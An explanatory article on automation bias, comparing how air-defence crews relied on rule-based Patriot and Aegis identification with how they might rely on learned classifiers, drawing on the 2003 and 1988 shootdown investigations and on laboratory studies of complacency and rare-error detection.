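# Automation bias with machine-learning classifiers and with rule-based combat systems

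## Automation bias, rule-based combat systems and learned classifiers

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, and so to repeat the aid's errors. Psychologists have found it among pilots, radiologists and medical students. In an early flight simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made that mistake, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026).

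Air-defence crews rely on automation to judge whether an object on the radar is a friend or an enemy. Since the 1980s, the software in Patriot, the US Army's truck-borne surface-to-air missile system, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard counterpart, has been able to make that judgement using rules written by engineers. Newer software learns to recognise targets from examples. Some researchers expect crews to overtrust this newer software more than they did the rule-based systems. Others argue that good design, testing and training can prevent this.

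### Errors at the console

An operator commits a *commission error* by acting on a wrong recommendation from an aid. In March 2003 a Patriot system in Kuwait marked a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired and killed the jet's two crew members, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

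An *omission error* is missing something because the aid did not flag it. Suppose an attacking aircraft enters a corridor reserved for friendly traffic and is labelled "assumed friend". Under the rules in the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the software does not assess the threat from any track with a friendly label, so the aircraft never joins the queue of targets to engage. An operator who watches the queue and overlooks the aircraft turning towards the airfield that the battery defends has made an omission error.

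Neither kind of error proves bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as bias only if evidence against the aid's advice was within the operator's reach, meaning that a person with the right expertise could have recognised it with effort. Data that nobody could have consulted under the workload at the time do not count. They separate a weak form of bias, in which the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator looks at it and follows the machine anyway. A prompt to check the evidence can help the first operator but may do nothing for the second.

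*Complacency* is a narrower term for checking an automated system less often than the task requires. It overlaps with the weak form of bias, but an operator can be complacent all night and make no mistakes if every label happens to be right. *Disuse*, by contrast, is rejecting advice that would have improved the decision. For example, an operator who has seen two false "hostile" labels might dismiss a third that is correct. Some studies call this algorithm aversion.

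Much reliance on machines is justified. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people by a wide margin on a task they cannot check in a reasonable time. The goal is *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy in the situation at hand. An operator with calibrated trust might accept a "hostile" label over an empty front line but question the same label near a busy air route.

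Trust is an attitude, though, and reliance is a behaviour, so an operator can have one without the other. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of tools that predict a defendant's future behaviour, yet preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of the decision. A crew might follow a console for a similar reason, and nobody could then tell from its actions whether it trusted the console.

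### A radar track and an image

*Rule-based classification* assigns an identity to a radar track by written criteria. In the Patriot of the U.S. Army manual, these include where the track came from, whether it has entered a prohibited or restricted zone, whether it is keeping to a safe-passage corridor, its speed, whether it is jamming, and how it answers an electronic challenge known as IFF (identification friend or foe). Each criterion carries positive or negative points. If w_i stands for the points attached to criterion i, and c_i is 1 when the track meets that criterion and 0 when it does not, the total is

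S = w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_n·c_n

and the label depends on which thresholds S has crossed. The manual leaves the real point values to a classified companion volume, so take some made-up ones. Let −50 or below mean hostile, +30 or above assumed friend, +60 or above friend, and everything between −50 and +30 unknown. An aircraft comes out of airspace that planners have marked as a hostile origin (−30) and crosses a restricted zone (−25). Its total is −55, and the software labels it hostile. If it then turns into a safe-passage corridor (+20), the total rises to −35 and the next evaluation, a few seconds later, makes it unknown. A valid reply to the encrypted form of the IFF challenge overrides the arithmetic, and the aircraft becomes a "true friend" at once.

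In the automatic engagement mode, under the middle of three weapons-control settings, the system may fire without further human action on a track labeled hostile, but not on one labeled unknown. In the semiautomatic mode, it ranks the threats and an operator presses the button to fire. The operator sees a symbol on the radar picture and, for a threatening track, its place in the ranking. The same screen can show the active zones and corridors, so a crew member who knows the criteria may be able to work out why a track was labeled hostile. The crew member can also change most labels with a switch.

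The manual nevertheless calls automatic identification the preferred mode. Its reason is that the software, with its criteria set properly, identifies tracks "more rapidly, reliably, and consistently" than people do. The argument for relying on the machine because it is usually right is therefore at least as old as Patriot. Aegis uses similar inputs. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists location, speed, course and IFF response among the grounds for Aegis's automatic labels.

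A *learned classifier* labels objects without anyone having written down what each kind looks like. Engineers collect thousands of pictures that people have already labelled, say as missile launcher, lorry or bus, and feed them to a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable internal weights. A training procedure compares the network's label for each picture with the human label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network usually gives the right label for pictures like those it trained on.

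Now a drone sends in a new picture. The network computes a raw score z for each class, perhaps 4.0 for launcher, 2.0 for lorry and 0.5 for bus. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these into shares of 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)]

Here that gives 0.86 for launcher, 0.12 for lorry and 0.03 for bus (these sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The highest share is the *confidence score*. If the designers set the threshold at 0.80, the operator sees a box around the vehicle with the word "launcher". Some displays also show the score. If they set the threshold at 0.90, the operator may see no box, which makes an omission error possible.

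This arithmetic does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.86 are right 86 percent of the time. The scores must also add up to 1 across the classes the network knows, so a mobile crane, which belongs to none of the three, still receives a score for each, possibly a high one for launcher.

With a learned classifier, the operator has nothing like the list of criteria behind a Patriot label. Specialists are not much better placed. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues studied a network that recognises military targets in synthetic aperture radar images, which are built from radar echoes. They write that understanding how such networks decide is a key challenge, and that researchers had rarely taken it up for this kind of image.

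Real systems mix hand-written rules and learned classifiers. The threshold on a confidence score is a written rule. A hand-written filter may pick out the bright patches in a sensor picture before a learned network sorts targets from clutter, and a network's label could also become one more criterion in a points system. Comparing rules with learning therefore often means comparing parts of the same system.

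### The argument and the reply

The case that learned classifiers will deepen automation bias has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Learned classifiers are right more often than the rules they replace.
2. People check a more reliable aid less.
3. The errors that remain are harder to anticipate.
4. Opacity, the degree to which a person cannot see why the system gave its answer, removes the cues that would prompt a check.
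5. Therefore operators will overtrust learned classifiers more deeply than they overtrust rule-based ones.

"More deeply" needs a definition, because the first two premises already imply more reliance, and more reliance on a better aid may be right. The useful measure is the *acceptance rate for wrong advice*, the share of an aid's wrong recommendations that operators accept. An experiment on pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, shows why this should be measured separately from reliance. Twenty-eight experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates they dropped their own view in favour of the AI's. The switch improved the answer in 29 of these and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in 38, a difference that a count of switches would hide. The study's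 7 percent bias rate (38 out of 560) is not an acceptance rate for wrong advice either, because it divides by all assisted estimates rather than by the number of times the AI was wrong.

A crew can be more biased in this sense and still have fewer accidents. In another made-up example, a rule-based aid mislabels 100 of 1,000 tracks and the crew accepts 40 of the wrong labels. A learned aid mislabels only 20 and the crew accepts 16. The acceptance rate for wrong labels has doubled from 40 to 80 percent, but the number of wrong decisions has fallen from 40 to 16. If the learned aid is then used in a new theatre with unfamiliar vehicles and weather, its errors might climb to 100 in 1,000 before the crew adjusts. At the same acceptance rate, the crew would make 80 wrong decisions, twice as many as with the rule-based aid. The acceptance rate therefore matters even when average accuracy is excellent,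 because the conditions of use may differ from those of training, a problem called *distribution shift*.

It also shows why the argument depends on its third and fourth premises. An operator who checks less because the aid errs less may have well-calibrated trust, provided the remaining checks fall on the doubtful cases. If the operator cannot tell which cases are doubtful and the display does not indicate them, the remaining checks are close to random.

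Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out most of this reasoning in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). The title alludes to work by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation often leaves people with a harder job. Endsley adds five ironies. The first is that AI is still not that intelligent. The second is that the more intelligent and adaptive it gets, the less people can understand it. Third, the more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings. Fourth, greater intelligence obscures its limits and biases, so people struggle to know when to use it. Fifth, the more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

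The third irony matters most here. It builds on Endsley's automation conundrum, which holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over in time. People could compensate if they knew when their awareness had declined, but they are poor judges of that. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, and 45 percent reported growing more complacent.

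Endsley argues that opacity makes matters worse because users must learn how a machine-learning system behaves from experience, and retraining may change that behavior. People also tend to anchor on a machine's recommendation and then look for evidence to support it, so a hidden software flaw can bias the search that should expose it.

This is a plausible extrapolation, and Endsley presents it as one, writing that "it can be argued" that the problem is worse with AI. The paper reviews research on automation in general and reports no experiment that compares a learned classifier with a rule-based one. Endsley also concedes that older automation was complex and opaque, which makes the fourth premise a claim about degree. The first irony is in tension with the first premise, because it is unclear why operators would come to rely so heavily on AI that is not very capable. The most likely explanation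 is that a classifier can be excellent on cases like its training data and poor on noisy or novel ones. Endsley's remarks on the chatbots of early 2023 are out of date, but the point about sensors and unfamiliar situations is the one that applies to target recognition.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) raised the same worry with the US Congress in *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), urging it to prohibit AI in defence and other critical applications unless the AI has safeguards and has passed careful testing, including tests of whether the people overseeing it can detect its errors. The society argues that the technology is unreliable and that its presence degrades its overseers' judgement, but only the second claim is about automation bias. Kahn and colleagues write that automation bias has become a greater challenge as AI systems have become more sophisticated, and point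 to hundreds of incidents involving untrained users, poor communication about a system's limits or missing policies. Those incidents show that the problem is common, but not that machine learning, rather than bad preparation, caused it.

The counterargument is that operators can keep their trust in line with a classifier's performance if its confidence scores are informative, testers have found where it fails, and training has let operators experience those failures before combat. On this view, deep overtrust results from careless design and preparation, which engineers and armed forces can correct.

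*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), classes brittleness and opacity as design problems that arise long before an operator uses the system. It argues that certifying a system before awarding a contract would show where it deserves trust and where it will most likely fail. ARI also holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, which counts against relying on training alone.

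The two sides overlap more than they appear to in the numbered argument. Kahn and colleagues consider automation bias tractable and recommend qualification standards for users. Endsley asks for training, for displays that show a system's limits, and for tests of the person and the machine together. An interview in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* describes Endsley as "a cautious optimist".

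They differ over how much such measures can achieve at a console. Endsley cites two meta-analyses in which greater transparency improved people's awareness and trust, but also work by Druce and colleagues in which users formed badly wrong ideas of how an AI system worked and kept them. Endsley notes that explanations of individual decisions have so far helped developers more than end users, and that people who must decide in real time may not have time to read them. For fast-moving tasks, Endsley prefers a display that continuously shows what the system perceives, its level of confidence, and how well it can handle the current situation.

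## How crews relied on rule-based systems: Patriot and Aegis

### Two shootdowns in 2003

The British Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because it was descending towards its base in Kuwait and did not answer the IFF challenge. The criteria were very broad because engineers had written them to catch the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have been matched much more closely to the threat from Iraq, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary.

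The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They knew little about other air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, so it did not reply to the encrypted IFF challenge. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge, which the Board thought made the accident more likely.

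This was probably not automation bias in the strict sense of Jovchevski and colleagues, who ask whether evidence against the machine's advice was within the operator's reach. The crew had very little such evidence within reach. They could have waited, and the Board judged that the software would probably have relabelled the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and waiting is hard for people who think a missile is about to hit them. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

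Commanders then tried to build in a pause by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this arrangement and its failure. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and helped investigate the shootdowns. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

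Accounts of the wrong label differ. A news report in the AI Incident Database, which draws on Central Command's summary, describes a battery that mistook the jet for a missile and a coordination centre that marked the jet's flight path as a missile track. In Hawley's version, interference created a false track, and the interceptor, searching with its own seeker for a missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18. He attributes the fatal mistake less to believing a label than to losing track of what the automation would do next. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias.

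### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

During the 30-day campaign, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. The ratio counts each flight separately, so a jet that flew many sorties is counted many times.

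With so few enemies in the sky, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong in a large share of the cases where it reports a missile. Let h be the share of real missiles that the software labels as missiles, and f the share of friendly flights that it mislabels as missiles. The share of missile labels that are correct is then

9h / (9h + 41,000f)

Suppose that the software labels every missile correctly (h = 1) and mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile (f = 0.0001). It would handle 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly, but it would still mislabel about four, so nearly a third of its 13 missile labels would be wrong. The true value of f is not public. The two shootdowns alone amount to about one flight in 20,000, but they were also two of the eleven targets Patriot engaged in the nine missile attacks and two accidents. A crew could therefore be right to trust Patriot's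 picture of the sky in general and still have good reason to doubt a missile symbol.

Patriot's crews had little encouragement to make that distinction. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It judged that this approach would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

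### Hawley's conclusion and the Navy's practice

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft and ambiguous tracks. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's reputation improved greatly. The Army then put less experienced people at the consoles and gave them less training.

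Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Even if a person sits at the console and policy requires human control, that person adds almost nothing to the decision. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semiautomatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better training might help, though Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for this job.

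Hawley draws on long experience and a close study of a few accidents, not a controlled comparison. The evidence carries extra weight because Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 working paper, eleven years before the shootdowns. These crews relied on Patriot partly because the Army had told them to, which complicates the idea that automation bias develops gradually as operators see a machine keep being right.

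If orders partly determine how much crews rely on a system, crews under different orders should rely on it to different degrees. Kahn and colleagues test this by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems have nearly the same modes, from manual identification to automatic fire that a human can halt. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics of Patriot training complained of "rote drills". On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning.

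The comparison is good evidence that crews of similar machines can have very different habits of reliance. It is weaker evidence about which habit is safer, because the two services had different missions and differed in much more than doctrine. The Navy manual also dates from 1991, three years after the Navy's own disaster, so it cannot show what sailors learned before the disaster and may reflect lessons from it. The manual's advice is not always cautious, since it requires crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes.

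### What Aegis showed on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and reports, as shown below.

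| | Aegis data shortly before launch | The crew's account |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,400 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, which any aircraft can use | Mode II, with a code the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Identity | "Unknown assumed enemy", then "F-14", both entered by operators | F-14 |

The last row matters because summaries of the case differ. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian one. The investigation does not support this. In an endorsement attached to it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft. An operator entered the first label under a standing order that applied to all tracks from Iran. Aegis showed data that pointed to an airliner but did not identify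 the aircraft as one. The first public account also differed from the investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the chairman had initially described the plane as diving and outside its normal air corridor, and that the investigation found the opposite on both points.

The F-14 label came from a reading on a separate IFF device. An operator had left the device pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew relied too much on that one reading, which never recurred, and made too little use of the altitude data that contradicted what the reading suggested.

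The false reports of descent came mainly from one petty officer, who called them out over the ship's internal circuit. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed them on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain had been aware of the aircraft as a threat for less than four minutes and was busy with the gunboats. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information.

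Much more contrary evidence was available here than in the Tornado case. An officer on the Vincennes called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. An operator on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged it to be an Iranian pilgrim flight. Medical specialists who advised the investigation suggested that the crew, convinced it faced an F-14, had unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it determined the decision to fire, while the head of Central Command thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal.

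### Who could see the rules

The Tornado inquiry supports, for engineers and investigators, the common claim that rule-based systems fail in ways people can understand. They could name the criteria that the aircraft had met, explain why those criteria were too loose and say how to tighten them. The crew, however, had only a symbol on a display and a minute to decide. They may not even have known how much weight to give the missing IFF reply. It was already one of the criteria behind the label, so anyone who treated it as a second reason to fire would have counted the same fact twice.

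Some failures arose outside the identification rules. In *Machine Failing*, Ding describes "ghost tracks", false missile trajectories that could appear when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Even a crew member who knew every identification criterion would have seen the false track.

Ding argues more broadly that such accidents begin years earlier, when the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, contractors design and build the system, and the people who will operate it have little influence until near the end, when changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with the system's forerunners and pushed for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings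 themselves during combat. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

Ding also revisits a possible cause of the false descent. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the Sides was using. Track number 4474 soon belonged to a distant friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, so a crew member who asked about 4474 could have received that plane's data. The investigation ruled out a mix-up involving 4131, but its timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew attributed to the airliner. The crew may therefore have confused the two aircraft, though the investigators also thought that someone might have read out falling range as falling altitude.

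A climb indicator might not have saved Flight 655, since the consoles already showed rising numbers and the adviser did not look at them. Still, the chairman recommended something very similar for the large screens, and the Secretary of Defense promised modified displays, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. Ding's case is strongest where engineers knew of a fault but it remained in equipment that was in use. The encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot to miss a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a patch but had not prioritized it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

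Written rules therefore help mostly before and after an engagement, when someone has time to read them and the authority to change them. During an engagement, a crew using a learned classifier might see the same symbol on the console, have the same minute to decide and be under the same orders to trust the system as a crew using a rule-based one.

### Using the accidents as a baseline

These cases can be compared by how an error reaches the operator, what evidence is available to contradict it and how easily engineers can find the cause afterwards. They cannot be used to calculate how often crews accepted wrong advice. That would require a count of all the wrong labels crews saw, including the ones they rejected, and the published investigations concentrate on cases that ended in disaster. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses from the 1991 war but gives no total.

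Even a total would be hard to interpret, because the Patriot crews' reliance reflected doctrine, thin training and broken communications as well as the software. A higher rate of reliance on a learned classifier might come from any of these. In an experiment, researchers can hold doctrine, training and communications constant, choose in advance which answers the aid will get wrong, and count how often people accept them.

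## Whether operators catch fewer errors when an aid is more reliable

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested the second premise, that people check a more reliable aid less. They usually have a volunteer fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitors for malfunctions and misses some of them.

### Watching over automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel themselves while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed low or high throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant-reliability automation were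 substantially worse at spotting its failures than those whose automation varied.

This is the classic demonstration of complacency, but it supports the second premise only indirectly. It compares automation whose reliability was steady with automation whose reliability changed, and the steady category included automation that was consistently poor. People seem to relax when an aid's performance never varies. Operators who used a classifier for months in the same place, on the same kinds of traffic, would see steady performance whether it erred on 20 percent of tracks or on 2 percent.

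*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a doctoral dissertation (Bailey, 2004), tested the effect of reliability more directly. In its two studies, people flew manually while monitoring a simulated aviation display. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and with highly reliable systems their monitoring got worse as they gained experience. The second study also tested whether people could catch a single failure in three sessions. Across both studies, trust rose with reliability, and monitoring got worse as trust rose.

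In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) described complacency as the difficulty people have in monitoring automation. This covers more than checking too rarely, since an operator may look at a display regularly and still miss what is wrong with it. Bailey found that the complexity of the monitoring task was one of the strongest influences on performance, so reliability alone did not explain how well operators did.

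In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants caught the miss, and 67 percent caught the false alarm. Those who overlooked the errors trusted the system more afterwards, while those who noticed them trusted it less. An overlooked error therefore looks like a success and raises trust when it should lower it. The experiment had no group with a less reliable system, so it cannot show how much of the poor detection was due to high reliability rather than the dullness of the job.

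An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers is the best evidence against the premise that operators catch fewer errors when an aid is more reliable. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. Participants detected about the same share of failures on all three, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally. They did worse under a higher workload. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, presumably because a false alarm puts something on the screen to inspect.

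The researchers concluded that people monitoring several displays trust the system as a whole by default. Because every participant saw all three displays, the study is a limited test of whether operators catch fewer errors when an aid is more reliable. People might well check less at a console where every display was 95 percent reliable. System-wide trust would also be a problem in air defence, because operators might trust a poor drone classifier too much when an excellent airliner classifier is on the same screen.

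### Busy operators and rare errors

Operators may monitor an aid poorly because their attention goes to other tasks. The 1993 study supports this explanation. Participants who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently, and the aid's reliability made no difference.

Having several tasks at once may not fully explain automation bias, so giving one crew member the single job of checking labels may not prevent it. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) screened 890 papers and kept 40 in which people could have verified the automation and done the task without it. Automation bias also appeared when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Identifying a radar track is more like making a diagnosis than watching a gauge, because the operator has to weigh speed, altitude, route and transponder replies together.

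Lyell and Coiera suggest that the common factor is cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands. The evidence for this is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns clinicians about prescribing errors. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed how often they did so, as the researchers had expected they would. When the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell sharply. The wider evidence is also limited, since few of the 40 studies in the review reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

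Another mechanism does not depend on trust in the machine. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, by Kunar, Watson and colleagues, describes the best-known demonstration, a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which participants searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

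Two changes seem to produce the extra misses. People stop searching sooner, and eye tracking shows that in most misses they stop before looking at the target. They also require stronger evidence before they report a target, although they can still tell targets from clutter equally well. Haste explains only part of the effect, which persisted when experimenters told people to slow down or made them wait before answering.

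The effect continues at much lower frequencies. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.92:

detection rate ≈ a + b · log(frequency)

On such a curve, each tenfold fall in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points, so a fall from one item in 100 to one in 1,000 lowers it about as much as a fall from one in 10 to one in 100.

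When an operator checks an automated aid, the aid's errors are the rare targets. Cutting the error rate from 20 percent to 2 percent makes them ten times rarer. If the prevalence effect applies here too, the operator will miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even without becoming lazier or more credulous.

It is less certain that trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar and colleagues describe a study in which Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms showing cancers into a screening service's normal work over six months. The readers missed more of these cancers than they did when cancers were common. But Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made little difference when people read medical images for several kinds of abnormality. In Kunar and colleagues' own laboratory experiments, volunteers looked for a rare cancer with a computer aid that marked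 suspicious areas. They missed fewer cancers when the aid marked the right place, but missed a large proportion when it was wrong.

### How seldom an operator meets a failure

If an aid errs at a rate e, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance that an operator meets none of them in n uses is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If an aid errs once in 1,000 uses, the chance of encountering no errors in 500 uses is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If it errs once in five uses, the chance of encountering none in 20 uses is about 1 percent. Operators of the less reliable aid therefore learn about its faults on their first shift, while most operators of the more reliable one could use it 500 times and know about its faults only from a manual.

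Even this overstates how much people learn, because they can learn only from errors they notice. If operators notice only 34 percent of errors, which is the share of people who caught the miss in the near-perfect experiment, the chance that they notice none in 500 uses rises to about 84 percent.

Chris Wickens, a psychologist at Colorado State University, calls such failures black swans. His presentation for the US National Academies, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, gives the example of a failure that occurs 0.1 percent of the time across all users but never happens to the typical individual. A safety office that collects reports from the whole fleet will know about the failure, but the typical operator will have experienced it only if an instructor staged one in training.

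An operator who has used an aid 500 times without it making an error can reasonably think it very good, at least under the conditions of those uses. If the aid's true error rate were above 0.6 percent, a run that long without an error would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

### Labels and recommendations

An aid's reliability is easy to confuse with its degree of automation, the term psychologists use for how much of the work it does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example. An alarm that identifies the specific emergency has a higher degree of automation than a general warning light, and an alarm that also recommends a response has an even higher degree.

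In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people make targeting decisions in a "sensor to shooter" simulation, with several kinds of automated help at two levels of reliability. At the higher level, the automation's errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. At the lower level, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of help. The people most affected by errors were therefore those who received recommendations from the more reliable aid, although 18 people is a small sample for comparing so many conditions.

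Wickens summarises the broader pattern with a lumberjack's saying, that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Wickens and three colleagues supports this. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and measured how closely performance followed the ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation helped while it worked. It was −0.34 after the automation broke down and people had to take over. Performance after a breakdown was most likely to suffer where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

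That result is often relevant to weapons, but it does not test the second premise. Replacing a rule-based classifier with a learned one that puts the same labels on the same screen does not change the degree of automation, even if the learned one is much more accurate. The meta-analysis suggests that a classifier's mistakes will be harder to catch if its labels feed a recommendation to fire, as they do when Patriot ranks targets in its semiautomatic mode.

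Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, and that researchers should derive principles from observing complex work instead of from laboratory tasks. The objection applies to much of the evidence on reliability, because many participants were students or other volunteers using simple displays. They also risked much less by missing a simulated malfunction than a crew does by missing a missile.

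### Trained sonar operators

A recent experiment answers part of that objection. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants scrolled through sonar images looking for objects of a given type, in four sessions spread over more than 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the participants clicked on a circle to accept or reject it.

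The participants accepted 27 percent of the wrong cues in the first session with the aid, 21 percent in the second and 23 percent in the third. These rates are fairly low. The participants also rejected between 17 and 22 percent of the correct cues, which is disuse. When they were well rested, the aid made no difference to how many targets they found. They found 79.4 percent with it and 78.7 percent without it.

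Exhaustion did not make participants accept more wrong cues, although their average trust in the aid fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale. This fits Wickens's observation that trust and reliance often correlate only weakly.

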